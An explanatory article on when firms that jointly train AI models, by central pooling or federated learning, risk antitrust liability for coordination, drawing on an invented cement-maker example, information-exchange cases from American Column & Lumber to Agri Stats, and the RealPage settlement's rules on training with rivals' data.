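# When Pooling Data to Train Shared AI Models Helps Rivals Coordinate

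## Shared models and what rivals need in order to coordinate

A shared model is an AI model that several firms train on data from each of them and can all use. Firms build such models because a single firm often has too few records to train a good one alone. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, lists proposals in reinsurance, drug discovery, health records and manufacturing. Some firms that might join such a project are rivals, and competition authorities have long worried that rivals who swap data will align their prices or output. Whether a shared model has that effect depends on what it predicts, who can inspect it and how the firms run the project.

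### An invented case: three cement makers

Suppose three cement makers, Ash, Beck and Cole, supply nearly all the cement in one country. Of every 100 tonnes they sell, Ash sells 50, Beck 30 and Cole 20. Each keeps a record of every building project it has supplied, with the type and size of the building, the district, the delivery dates, the tonnage and the price. The three agree to train a model that predicts from a project's description how many tonnes of cement it will need each month. Each firm then runs the model on the public register of building permits to forecast total demand in every district.

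They have an innocent reason to want this. Kilns are expensive to stop and restart, so a bad forecast costs money. Ash, which has the most data, may still hesitate. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, modeled two competing firms and found that the firm with less data always gains from joint training, while the firm with more wants to join only if competition is mild or the gap in data is small. *MarS-FL* (2021) describes the same reluctance among large digital banks, which fear that a joint credit model would help their smaller competitors. Meng and colleagues assume that the firms still set prices separately, so their result covers who joins but not collusion.

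### How the firms could train the model, and who sees what

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its outputs. One weight in the cement model might stand for the tonnes of cement that go into an ordinary new house.

The simplest way to train a shared model is central pooling. Each firm copies its records to one place, usually the computers of an intermediary, a third party that collects rivals' data and returns statistics, advice or a model. The intermediary adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit the records as closely as possible, then gives the firms either the weights or a service that answers queries. By then the intermediary holds every delivery and every price of all three firms.

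In federated learning, each participant keeps its own records. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for training on mobile phones. Avent and colleagues broadened the definition to include small groups of organisations, typically between 2 and 100. For the cement makers, a round of training runs as follows.

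1. A server sends the current weights to Ash, Beck and Cole.
2. Each firm trains the model on its own records. Firm $k$ repeats the step $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla F_k(w)$. Here $F_k$ is the model's average error on that firm's records, $\nabla F_k$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets how far each step moves the weights the other way.
3. Each firm sends back its update, which is the change it has made to the weights.
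4. The server averages the three results in proportion to the number of records behind each: $w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_k$, where $n_k$ is firm $k$'s number of records and $n$ the total.
5. The server sends out the average and the next round begins. Training stops, as a European Union (2025) briefing on the technique explains, after a fixed number of rounds or once the model performs well enough.

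Suppose the server starts a round with the weight for a new house at 18 tonnes. Training on Ash's records changes it to 20, on Beck's to 19 and on Cole's to 15. If each firm's share of the records matches its share of sales, the average is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 19 + 0.2 × 15 = 18.7, and all three firms receive it. Ash knows it contributed 10, so it can work out that Beck and Cole together contributed 8.7, but it can't tell how much came from each. If Ash and Beck had trained without Cole, the same subtraction would have let Ash work out Beck's exact figure.

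| | Central pooling | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw delivery records | The intermediary has everyone's | Each firm has only its own |
| Each firm's update | No such thing exists | The server's operator, unless encryption hides it |
| The averaged model after each round | The intermediary | The server's operator and every firm in the round |
| Finished weights | The intermediary, and the firms if it hands them over | Normally every firm |
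| Outputs | Every firm that uses the model | Every firm that uses the model |

The entries on updates and averaged models follow the threat analysis by Avent and colleagues. Every participating organisation usually receives the finished model, according to *DHSA* (2022), a paper on encrypting updates. Federated learning greatly changes who can see the raw records, but not who can see the outputs. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less, but they conceded that participants must still place some trust in the server. Avent and colleagues stated that basic federated learning comes with no formal guarantee of privacy.

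### What firms need in order to coordinate

Rivals find it hard to raise prices together, because each firm gains by undercutting the others while they keep their prices high. According to the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note for competition authorities, rivals typically need a common understanding of what each will do, a way to monitor whether everyone sticks to it, and a credible way to punish anyone who doesn't. The OECD's test for any exchange of information is whether it makes one or more of these easier.

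Reaching a common understanding is hard even for firms that would all like higher prices. If Ash raises its price by £5 a tonne, Beck and Cole have to guess whether Ash faces higher fuel costs or is inviting them to follow.

A shared demand model can help a firm detect secret discounts by its rivals. Suppose the country normally uses 100,000 tonnes of cement a month and Cole normally sells 20,000 of them. In May Cole sells 16,000. Either builders needed less cement, or Ash or Beck has been secretly offering discounts to Cole's customers. Cole runs the shared model over the projects under way in May. If the model estimates demand at 80,000 tonnes, Cole still has its usual fifth of the market, and weak demand explains the drop. If it estimates 100,000, Cole has lost 4,000 tonnes to a rival. Since the 1960s, economists have regarded the difficulty of telling weak demand from secret price-cutting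 as a main obstacle to cartels, and the OECD lists the ability to tell them apart as one way information helps collusion.

Punishment deters secret discounts only if rivals notice them quickly enough. Suppose a secret discount earns Ash an extra £1 million a month until the others notice, and the price war that follows costs it £3 million. Ash comes out £1 million ahead if the others take four months to notice, but loses £1 million if they take two.

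How much the shared model adds depends on what the firms could work out without it. Cole could build a less accurate forecast from its own records, and official statistics may already reveal total demand. According to the OECD, extra information matters most in opaque markets with few sellers, similar products, steady demand and high barriers to entry.

Cement has most of these features. In January 2014 the Competition Commission, then the UK's market investigator, concluded that coordination in Britain's cement market was likely to be raising prices. Martin Cave, who chaired the inquiry, complained that the established producers "know too much about each other's businesses" and were concentrating on keeping their market shares, according to The Construction Index's *What is it about cement* (2014). The inquiry estimated the cost to customers at £180 million from 2007 to 2011.

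Part of the remedy was to make the market less transparent. *The Cement Market Data Order 2016* (2016), issued by the Commission's successor, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), barred producers from publishing their own production and sales volumes for five years. An industry body may receive only totals that cover at least three producers and are at least three months old, and only from an independent third party. The minimum of three rests on the same arithmetic as the house weight above, since a producer that subtracts its own figure from a three-producer total is left with the sum of its two rivals' figures.

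Under those terms, a company that Ash, Beck and Cole jointly funded would not count as independent, so they could not send it their recent individual volumes for pooling. Federated updates are a harder case because the CMA wrote the order for volume data, and an update is a list of changes to model weights that a firm calculates from such data.

### What counts as an agreement

The Commission did not accuse the cement makers of breaking the law. According to a UK paper for the OECD (2015), such a finding exposes no company to fines and leads only to a decision about how to make the market work better. Economists speak of coordination whenever rivals keep prices up by anticipating one another's reactions, but competition statutes mostly forbid something narrower, an agreement.

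In the United States, the three cement makers do not break section 1 of the Sherman Act just because they all raise their prices by 5% in the same week. They could do so independently, since they burn the same fuel and can often find out one another's list prices. If Beck follows Ash because it expects to earn more, Beck has made its own decision, and a court could hardly order it to ignore a price it can see. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007) traces the rule to *Theatre Enterprises*, a 1954 judgment under which parallel action is lawful even when each firm knows how the others will probably respond. Since the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs who allege parallel conduct have also had to allege facts that point to a prior agreement for their case to go ahead.

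An agreement need not be written or explicit. The OECD describes a Japanese case in which executives of three shutter manufacturers met in March 2008 and discussed rising steel costs and their pricing intentions. All three then raised prices by close to 10%. In 2023 the Tokyo High Court upheld the finding of a "meeting of minds", although nobody had produced a written agreement and the companies argued that the talk had been too general to amount to one. EU law also covers "concerted practices", which fall short of a full agreement. In the *Eturas* case, the operator of a travel booking system told agencies through the system that it was capping discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that agencies that knew of the message and did not publicly distance themselves could be liable. The technical cap alone did not prove that an agency had taken part.

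Courts must then decide how much proof of harm to demand. American judges treat price fixing between rivals as illegal per se, without asking whether prices rose. When rivals only exchange competitively sensitive information, such as non-public prices, costs or output plans, judges generally apply the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The nearest European equivalent of per se treatment is a restriction "by object". The OECD finds that authorities most readily infer harm when the information is private, firm-specific and about the future.

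A hub-and-spoke arrangement is coordination among rivals through a common intermediary, such as a supplier or a software company. Engineers also use the term for the structure of federated learning, in which the server is the hub and the participants are the spokes. The legal analysis depends on what passes through the hub and what the firms know about it, not on the shared term.

### Three routes from a joint model to coordination

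Most obviously, a participant could learn a rival's secrets from the project. Researchers have recovered facts about training data from model updates and from finished models, and the cement makers would not always need a clever attack. If only Cole delivers to the northern district, a forecast of demand there is a forecast of Cole's sales. If the model has a separate weight for that district, only Cole's records will have informed it. Ash and Beck could then check Cole's likely volumes month by month, which helps with monitoring. Such a leak becomes less useful as the data age, so rivals would learn much less from a model that the firms train once on five-year-old deliveries than from one they retrain every week.

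Rivals can also coordinate by acting on the same advice, even if none of them learns a secret. Suppose encryption is perfect and Ash, Beck and Cole see only the forecast. If the forecast is 100,000 tonnes and each firm is used to its historical share, all three know without communicating that Ash "should" make 50,000, Beck 30,000 and Cole 20,000. A common forecast combined with stable shares works much like a table of quotas. It becomes a coordination device, which is an arrangement that makes it easier for rivals to agree, check on each other or punish departures from the agreement, or that replaces their independent decisions.

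Not every parallel reaction to a forecast is collusion. Better information about demand also helps firms match supply to need, and the OECD lists fewer shortages and smaller price spikes among the possible gains. If three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% of output each plan from their own forecast, with independent errors of the same typical size, the errors partly cancel. The typical error in total output is then about 62% of what it would be if all three followed one equally accurate forecast (√(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.62). A shared forecast therefore has to be much more accurate than the separate ones before it steadies the market. Its errors would cause gluts as well as shortages, and a cartel would want to avoid gluts.

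The last way a shared model can help rivals coordinate is through the people who run the project. Someone has to choose the model and its settings and find out why it fails, and Avent and colleagues note that this holds even in designs with no central server. Among three cement makers, that means regular meetings. An engineer asks why Beck's deliveries collapsed in June, and Beck's engineer answers that a kiln is down and will stay down until September. The answer helps clean the data, but it also tells Beck's two main rivals about its future output, and encrypting the model updates does not prevent that. Project rules can create commitments too. A rule that every member must base its production plan on the forecast would turn advice into something close to an agreement on output. The OECD reports that when authorities examine trade associations, they look at the design of meetings, the minutes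 and who had access to raw data. A training project would leave the same kinds of evidence.

### How close the model lies to price and output

The same training method can produce models with very different risks. A shared pricing tool poses the most direct risk, because its output is the price on which the firms compete. If Ash, Beck and Cole all charge what one tool recommends, the recommendation gives them a common understanding, and the provider may be the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The US Department of Justice's case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, concerned a tool of this kind. A model that isn't called a pricing tool can pose almost as direct a risk. The joint credit model in *MarS-FL* predicts whether a borrower will repay, and the banks use the prediction to set the loan's interest rate.

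The demand forecast is less directly tied to coordination, because each cement maker still chooses its own price and output. But the firms use the forecast directly to decide how much to produce, and it helps each of them work out what the others did. The difference is small because volume matters as much as price in this industry.

A fraud detector that banks train together returns the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Banks that act on the same score will block the same payments, which could shut a customer out of all of them, but this does little to help them raise fees. The main risk of coordination comes from the training data, which may reveal a rival's payment volumes or large customers, and from what their staff discuss at project meetings.

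A drug-discovery model might predict whether a chemical compound will bind to a given protein. Pricing decisions are years away at that stage, and most candidate compounds never reach a market. The OECD treats technical information as generally lower risk when it has no link to the matters on which rivals coordinate. But drug companies also compete in research, and a model that revealed which proteins a rival has been testing could show a company where to speed up and where it could slow down without falling behind.

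## Court and agency cases on information exchange

The closest precedents for the cement makers' project do not involve AI. Since the 1920s, American courts have judged schemes in which rivals send business records to a trade association or consultant and get statistics back, and European authorities have since decided similar cases. Firms usually defend such schemes by citing one or more of four safeguards: the figures are averages, they are too old to matter, they are anonymous, or a third party handled them. Firms that train a shared model could often claim all four, since the model combines many records, is trained on past data, produces output without names, and may come from an intermediary.

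### From lumber to cardboard boxes

In *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), the Supreme Court considered a plan among 365 hardwood lumber makers that ran only about 5% of the country's hardwood mills but produced a third of its hardwood lumber. Each firm sent the trade association daily reports of every sale, including the buyer's name and the price, and monthly figures for production and stock. The association could audit the reports. In return, each firm received details of the other members' sales for as long as it kept reporting. Members also met regularly and answered questionnaires about how much they planned to produce, and the association's manager of statistics urged them not to overproduce.

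The Court found an illegal combination to restrict output and raise prices, although no firm had promised to charge a particular price. The majority thought that genuine competitors would never give each other such detailed information, and it noted that prices had risen steeply in 1919. Justice Brandeis dissented because he thought the plan gave small, scattered sawmills the market knowledge large companies already had, and that banning it might push them to merge.

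Four years later the Court approved a trade association's statistics in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925). The association's 22 members made about 70% of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring, a much larger share of their market than the lumber firms had. But it collected figures only on completed sales, and by the time of the judgment its summaries no longer linked figures to particular members. It also published the summaries, so customers could read them. Members received average production costs and a booklet of freight rates, from which they could have calculated a uniform delivered price, but the government did not prove that they did. The Court held that firms may share general information about past business if they don't use it to agree on prices or output. The kind of information, and what firms did with it, evidently mattered more than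 how concentrated the market was.

The defendants in *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969) were eighteen makers of corrugated boxes, which shipped about 90% of the boxes made in the southeastern United States. They exchanged prices without an association or reports. One maker would ask another what price it had last charged or quoted to a particular customer, and the other answered because it expected the same in return. Three dissenting justices saw no proof of harm, because the requests were irregular, prices were drifting down and new firms kept entering. The majority reasoned that because makers' boxes are much alike and buyers order only what they need, a seller that knows a rival's exact price will match it and has little reason to go lower. The Court concluded that the exchange had stopped prices from falling further, and held it illegal.

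*United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) was a criminal case against makers of plasterboard, an industry in which eight companies had about 94% of sales. The companies phoned one another to check what customers had told them about rival offers, and argued that a law against price discrimination made the calls necessary. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, but it also held that exchanging price information is not illegal per se. It named the structure of the industry and the nature of the information as two factors for judging an exchange. Doha Mekki, then second in command of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, still called them useful filters in *Remarks at GCR Live* (2023).

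### Averages that rivals can undo

The next major case, *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), concerned averaged data. An employee sued 14 oil and petrochemical companies that surveyed one another's pay for managers, professionals and technical staff. The companies employed most such workers in the industry, and a consulting firm compiled the results. A trial judge dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it in an opinion by Sonia Sotomayor, now a Supreme Court justice. According to the complaint, some averages covered as few as three employers, so the companies could largely reconstruct one another's figures. The data covered current and planned pay, and the companies did not show the results to employees, who might have used them to bargain. The ruling let the lawsuit proceed but did not establish that pay had fallen.

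Sotomayor also explained that a group of firms is not immune just because it is large. A group of 14 is more likely to need an organised exchange to coordinate than a handful of firms, which can often monitor one another without help.

### The 1996 safety zone and its withdrawal

Two broad factors give a company little certainty in advance. In 1996 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) offered health-care providers a safety zone, a published set of conditions under which they would normally not challenge a survey of prices or wages. A survey qualified if it met all of these conditions:

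1. A third party ran it, such as a government agency, a consultant, a university or a trade association.
2. The data were at least three months old.
3. At least five providers contributed to each published statistic.
4. No provider's data made up more than 25% of a statistic, by weight.
5. Recipients could not identify what any particular provider charged or paid.

The 25% cap addresses a problem that a minimum number of participants can't solve. If one of five hospitals employs 80% of the nurses and pays them $40 an hour, while the other four employ 5% each and pay $30, the weighted average is $38. A small hospital that assumes the other small ones pay what it pays can calculate the big hospital's wage exactly: (38 − 0.2 × 30) ÷ 0.8 = 40. Ash, Beck and Cole would have failed both requirements, because there are only three of them and Ash and Beck each have more than 25% of sales.

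Mekki announced in February 2023 that the Department was withdrawing the policy, and the FTC did the same that July. She complained that companies had applied the safety zone to industries it was never written for, and that harmful exchanges could meet most or all of its conditions. She said that an intermediary could make an exchange more harmful, and that having five participants did not make one safe, especially if together they held much of the market. On the three-month rule, she argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms can "increase the competitive value of historical data", and that algorithms can reveal a competitor's strategy from old, aggregated data.

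A manager at the cement maker Ash who reads that its rival Cole charged £90 a tonne last winter learns little about Cole's price today. But a model trained on several years of Cole's old prices, alongside fuel costs, might detect that Cole adds £2 a tonne whenever coal rises by £10. Ash could then enter today's coal price and estimate Cole's current price. The estimate would stay useful until Cole changed how it sets prices, however old the records were.

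Mekki made the argument in general terms and cited no case in which a firm had worked out a rival's strategy from old averages. She had stronger evidence for her objection to the five-participant rule. In July 2022 the Justice Department had reached a settlement over an exchange of wage data, which it alleged had included at least 15 poultry processors over the years. The settlement would bar the consulting firm involved and its president from the industry.

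### What the Justice Department argues now

The Department has set out its position in statements of interest, which are briefs it files in lawsuits between private parties. In November 2023, it argued in tenants' suits over RealPage's rent-setting software that landlords who jointly adopt a pricing algorithm can be fixing prices. In a 2024 statement in a case about pork, it argued that sharing information can violate section 1 of the Sherman Act without proof of any agreement on prices, according to the law firm Wiley's *Recent DOJ Settlements, Statements Provide Guidance to Manage Information Sharing Antitrust Risk*.

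In a 2026 case, grocery chains and distributors accused makers of frozen potato products of exchanging sensitive data through an outside analytics platform. The makers replied that the data were historical, aggregated and anonymised, according to Weil's *Piqued My Interest*. The Department of Justice answered that an exchange counts as concerted action, the legal term for acting together, when each participant expects information in return. Mondaq's *DOJ Serves Up a Statement of Interest With a Side of Fries* notes that the Department had taken this position before. The reasoning resembles that in *Container*, where each box maker answered rivals' requests for information because it expected them to answer its own later. According to Mondaq's *Crying Fowl*, the Department's view is that a court should then ask whether the exchange would tend to suppress competition, even if the data are averaged,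 anonymous or old.

On this reasoning, Ash, Beck and Cole could not deny acting together, because each contributes to the model on the understanding that the others will. The dispute would be about the exchange's effects on competition, because the Department still accepts the rule of reason for such exchanges, as the OECD notes.

On 25 March 2026 the Department filed a statement of interest, which doesn't bind the judge, in a private case about turkey. It took no position on the merits, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In October a federal judge in Illinois let some buyers take claims against Tyson and one other company to trial and ended the claims against other defendants by summary judgment, as Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit* reported. South Korea's Supreme Court held in 2015 that the competition authority could not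 infer a cartel from an information exchange alone, and in 2020 legislators amended the law to cover exchanges expressly.

### Tractors, borrowers and banks in Europe

In 1992 the European Commission prohibited an information exchange that contained no prices, run by eight manufacturers and importers with about 87% of UK tractor sales. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 1998 (*John Deere v Commission*). A data-processing company had used the forms that owners filed to register new tractors to produce reports showing each member how many tractors every other member had sold, by model and by area, down to a single dealer's territory. The Commission had not shown that prices rose, but the judges accepted that, in such a concentrated market, detailed and recent sales figures removed the uncertainty that made rivals compete, because a dealer who won sales with a discount could expect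 rivals to notice.

The same court was more lenient in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006). Spanish lenders used a shared register to check whether loan applicants had unpaid debts. The court held that such a register does not restrict competition by its nature, because it helps lenders judge the risk that a borrower won't repay. It also would not normally restrict competition in its effects, provided that the market was not highly concentrated, lenders could not identify one another through the register, and all of them could use it on equal terms. This is the most useful precedent for banks that want to train a joint credit model, although a register only supplies facts about a borrower, while a model's risk score comes closer to setting the price of the loan.

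*Banco BPN* (2024) concerned information about the banks themselves. In 2019 the Portuguese competition authority fined 14 banks a total of €225 million for exchanging credit spreads (the margins they add to a benchmark interest rate), risk variables and each bank's lending figures. It did not allege that they had fixed prices or divided customers. A Portuguese court asked the EU court for guidance. The EU court ruled that an exchange of confidential, strategic information can restrict competition by object when it removes uncertainty about what rivals will do, and that planned spreads were such information. A Lisbon appeals court found in 2025 that the authority had run out of time to punish the banks, but its decision left the EU ruling in place.

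The European Commission's 2010 guidelines presumed that a firm's individual data were historic once they were more than a year old, but the 2023 version dropped the fixed period. Companies must now consider how often firms in the market renegotiate, how long contracts last and the age of the information managers normally use for decisions. A supermarket's price from last month may already be historic, while a price in an annual contract signed ten months ago is still in force. The US Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) makes the same point about contracts that firms renew only once or twice a year.

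The same factors apply to the cement makers. Training on two-year-old prices would be safer if prices change weekly than if contracts run for three years. Firms would also have to ask whether the model had learned patterns that last longer than the prices, a question the guidelines' list does not directly cover.

### Proving harm in Norway and Spain

Outside by-object cases, an authority has to show anticompetitive effects, and two recent European attempts to do so had opposite outcomes. In Norway, the three big grocery groups, Coop, NorgesGruppen and Rema, employed "price hunters" who collected prices in each other's shops and shared them in bulk several times a day. Although any shopper could see the prices, the competition authority fined the chains 4.9 billion kroner in 2024, and an appeals tribunal upheld the decision. The authority had explained step by step how the exchange changed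 the chains' incentives. A chain that cut the price of milk in the morning could expect its rivals to match it within hours, so the cut would win few customers. A chain that raised a price could see at once whether the others had followed, and could reverse the increase at little cost if they had not.

In Spain, the dominant wholesaler, Logista, gave Philip Morris, Altadis and JTI near-real-time figures on daily cigarette deliveries by province. The Spanish competition authority found in 2019 that this exchange had reduced uncertainty between the three manufacturers, but a national court annulled the decision in 2025. The court found that the authority had not shown how the market would have developed without the exchange. Some of the alleged effects appeared even where manufacturers had lost access to the data, did not appear for other tobacco products in the same service, and supposedly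 began in 2008, although the exchange dated from the late 1990s. The court also thought that delivery figures mainly served logistics, and did not see how manufacturers could use them to influence the factors on which they competed.

The Norwegian authority won a case about public prices, while the Spanish authority lost one about private, firm-specific data. An authority that challenged a shared demand model would probably face the Spanish court's questions, because a demand forecast is less directly tied to price than a shelf label is. It would have a stronger case if some firms had joined late, or if prices had changed after the project stopped. The US government had the latter kind of evidence against Agri Stats.

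### How Agri Stats worked

Agri Stats, an Indiana company founded in 1985, collects data from meat processors and sells them reports. Its subscribers accounted for more than 90% of US sales of broilers (chickens raised for meat), 80% of pork and 90% of turkey, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*. The Justice Department sued the company in September 2023, and six states joined. The government describes the business mainly in its complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026). Agri Stats denies breaking the law.

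When a processor subscribed, a specialist spent two to three weeks connecting its accounting system to Agri Stats. The processor then sent in its ledgers almost automatically, including costs, bird weights, wages, and the customer and price for every sale. Agri Stats audited the figures, converted them to common units, and returned "books" hundreds of pages long, with many figures broken down by company or plant. Weekly reports held data 6 to 13 days old, and monthly reports 30 to 60 days old. Under a policy called "give-to-get", subscribers had to submit data for all their plants. Agri Stats refused to sell the books to supermarkets, restaurants, farmers or workers.

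The sales reports compared each processor's price for a narrowly defined product, such as boneless chicken breast of a certain weight and packaging, with its competitors' average price for the same product. They also showed the processor's rank, for example fifth out of six, and how much more it would earn at the national average price or at the price of the top quarter. A processor ranked near the bottom knew that a buyer who refused a price increase would struggle to find the product cheaper elsewhere. Some categories had only two participants, so each could closely estimate the other's price by subtracting its own.

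Other reports showed output. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms, a chicken producer, told investors that it made no sense to expand because he could see from Agri Stats data that "nobody's going to ramp up". Many figures omitted the names of companies and plants, but Agri Stats gave subscribers lists of participants, and the government called the anonymity loose. Some processors tied executives' bonuses to how their profit margins compared with competitors', which rewarded high margins more than extra sales. An executive at Smithfield, a pork producer, summed up Agri Stats' consulting advice as "Just raise your price."

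Auditing also removed a weakness of ordinary cartels, whose members may lie to one another about their sales. The lumber association in 1921 had audited its members' reports for similar reasons, and like Agri Stats it cut off firms that didn't contribute. Federated learning has no built-in audit, but a consortium that tests the quality of every member's data, as it may need to do to train a good model, would be making some of the same checks.

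The government's economic expert, Marc Rysman, found that when Agri Stats showed a product as cheap, processors were nearly twice as likely to raise its price as they were to lower the price of a product it showed as expensive. In a competitive market the two should happen at about the same rate. Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 because of private lawsuits, and Rysman estimated that, after adjusting for other influences, prices then fell by up to 14.7% for pork and up to 13.6% for turkey. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% when Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and fell by about 8.6% after it stopped.

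These are the strongest numbers in any of the cases here, and they address the gap that caused the Spanish decision to fail, but they are still one side's evidence. The government's largest estimates were for pork and turkey, and the pandemic disrupted meat plants within months of the reports ending, so the results depend on how well Rysman allowed for that disruption. Agri Stats argued that there was no empirical evidence of market-wide price increases or output cuts, and that its reports resembled ordinary benchmarking studies that help firms reduce costs, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). Its president, Eric Scholer, said the reports had helped chicken producers expand, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026). In April 2026, the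 judge refused to end the case before trial. It would have been the first federal enforcement trial about information exchange in decades, but the two sides settled in May, days before it was due to start.

### The proposed Agri Stats settlement

The proposed judgment, which the government filed on 7 May 2026 and corrected on 15 May, would end the sales reports and any consulting based on prices. Agri Stats could still report on production, costs and labour, but mostly as averages for the whole industry or for each quarter of it. It could no longer tell subscribers who was taking part or how participants ranked. Data would have to be at least 45 days old on average, and data that reflect a production decision could not be reported until at least 90 days after that decision. Starting on 1 April, for example, reports could include February's figures, which would then be 32 to 59 days old.

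Agri Stats would also have to sell most of its reports to any interested buyer in the United States, on reasonable terms and without asking for data in return. A monitor chosen by the government would oversee the company for up to seven years. The judgment would last ten years unless the government asked the court to end it after seven.

For averages that cover at least half the sales of a type of meat, the proposed judgment requires data from at least three processors, none of which may supply more than 70%. These limits are looser than those of the 1996 safety zone, which required five contributors and capped each at 25%. The Department withdrew that safety zone for understating the risks. If three processors supply 70%, 20% and 10% of the data, the second can subtract its own data from the average and get a figure that is seven-eighths the largest firm's. The proposed judgment is stricter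 in other ways, because the safety zone allowed price surveys and did not require anyone to share the results with customers.

Critics object that the settlement leaves too much of Agri Stats' business intact. The company would still receive sensitive data, and in Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting*, Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project said processors could get around the limits by making more of their data public. A critic quoted in Raw Story's *'It's a gut punch'* said the deal "legalizes meat price-fixing" as long as big retailers are included. The settlement also lets a subsidiary, Express Markets, keep publishing its price reports. The Justice Department defends this by arguing that those reports are less detailed and that anyone can buy them. Any new product category in the reports would have to cover at least five processors, none with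 more than half of sales.

Letting buyers see the reports may well help supermarkets bargain, but it won't necessarily lower prices. The Norwegian grocers were also watching prices that every customer could see, and concrete prices in Denmark rose after the government began publishing them.

The settlement still needs the court's approval. On 18 May 2026 the judge entered an interim order that binds Agri Stats to the terms while he considers them. The Federal Register published the proposal on 5 June, which opened a 60-day public comment period. No report of a final ruling had appeared by late November. The judge must decide whether the settlement is in the public interest, but under earlier rulings he must defer heavily to the Department and cannot rewrite the terms. Agri Stats has admitted nothing, so even if he approves the settlement, no court will have ruled on whether the reports were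 illegal.

Separate private settlements would change the reports in similar ways. In August 2026, consumers who bought chicken asked a court for final approval of their settlement (Martin, *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms*, 2026). Direct buyers of pork did the same that month for a settlement that would apply if Agri Stats resumed its pork reports (MLex, *Direct purchasers ask for final nod on deal with Agri Stats*, 2026).

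| Safeguard | What it was meant to prevent | A case where it failed | Legal weight now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Rivals reading one firm's prices or output from the statistics | *Todd v. Exxon*: the complaint said employers could undo averages of as few as three companies | Helps if nobody can work back to a single firm. US agencies no longer publish a safe minimum number for health care |
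| Age of data | Rivals using the data to predict or punish each other's current conduct | Agri Stats: the government objected even to monthly reports with data 30 to 60 days old, though the case settled without a ruling | No fixed safe age in current US or EU guidance. The test is how quickly prices and contracts change in that market |
| Anonymity | Rivals linking a figure to a particular firm | Agri Stats: the government said lists of participants and plant-level figures let processors forecast competitors' plans | Counted in the lenders' favour in *Asnef-Equifax*. The US Justice Department says anonymous data can still carry risk |
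| Intermediary | Rivals seeing each other's raw records or talking directly | UK tractor exchange: a data company processed the forms but passed on each rival's sales | Little on its own. Authorities look at what the intermediary passes on, and may pursue it too |

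## The RealPage judgment and its rules for training on rivals' data

RealPage, a Texas software company, sold landlords rent recommendations from software it had trained on the records of competing landlords. This was closer to a shared model than what Agri Stats sold, which was statistics about meat processors for their rivals to use. The government sued RealPage in August 2024, and the two sides settled in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains the most detailed legal rules so far on training a model with competitors' data, and an impact statement filed the same day gives the department's reasons for them.

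### How the software used landlords' records

RealPage licenses three pricing products. Two of them, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, took data from the programs in which landlords record leases and payments, including RealPage's own OneSite. The data covered rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy forecasts. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that commented on the settlement, describes nightly updates that included the rent each tenant paid after discounts, which no listing website shows. The third product, Lease Rent Options, relied on figures that landlords typed in themselves, which sometimes included non-public information about competitors.

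Suppose two neighbouring apartment buildings, Park Court and River House, had different owners who both used RealPage's software. RealPage trained its models on River's records, along with those of many other buildings. Then, when Park's manager wanted a rent for a two-bedroom flat, the software used competitors' current figures, including River's, as inputs to the recommendation.

The software also used competitors' data to set a price floor and ceiling. The government alleged that it would not recommend a rent below the floor but could recommend one above the ceiling. Rules called guardrails could also override the models. One raised the recommended rent once a building had filled its target number of flats of a given type.

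The complaint, which the government amended in January 2025 to add six property management companies, alleged two violations of section 1 of the Sherman Act: that landlords agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage, and that they agreed to align their pricing by using its software. The government also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software, arguing that vendors that did not collect rival landlords' confidential data could not compete with it. RealPage settled without admitting the allegations.

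All three routes from a joint model to coordination appear in these allegations. The software used rivals' secrets, it gave competing landlords recommendations from the same source, and, according to the complaint, landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings.

### The line between training and runtime

The judgment defines model training as "any process of analyzing data" to create or adjust a model so that its predictions improve. Runtime operation is anything the software does while it runs, including producing a price. For example, RealPage is training a model when it uses past leases to estimate how often tenants renew after a 5% increase, and applying that estimate to a particular tenant at Park Court is runtime operation.

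The definition of training covers analysing data to adjust a model, wherever the data are stored. A landlord that trained a model on its own computers and sent only an update to a server would still meet this definition, so federated learning would count as training on rivals' data even though no landlord shared its records.

At runtime, RealPage may not use non-public data from buildings with other owners. The Department says it wants each recommendation to rest only on an owner's own non-public data and on public information. The software can therefore still use River's advertised rent when it prices a flat at Park, but not River's discounts or vacancies.

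The judgment makes two narrow exceptions. If a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's data for it, but only from a different metropolitan area. RealPage may not use the same data this way for two competing owners in one area. RealPage may also make limited use of answers from telephone and email surveys of landlords that it conducted up to 30 September 2024, but it may not run new surveys to help set rents.

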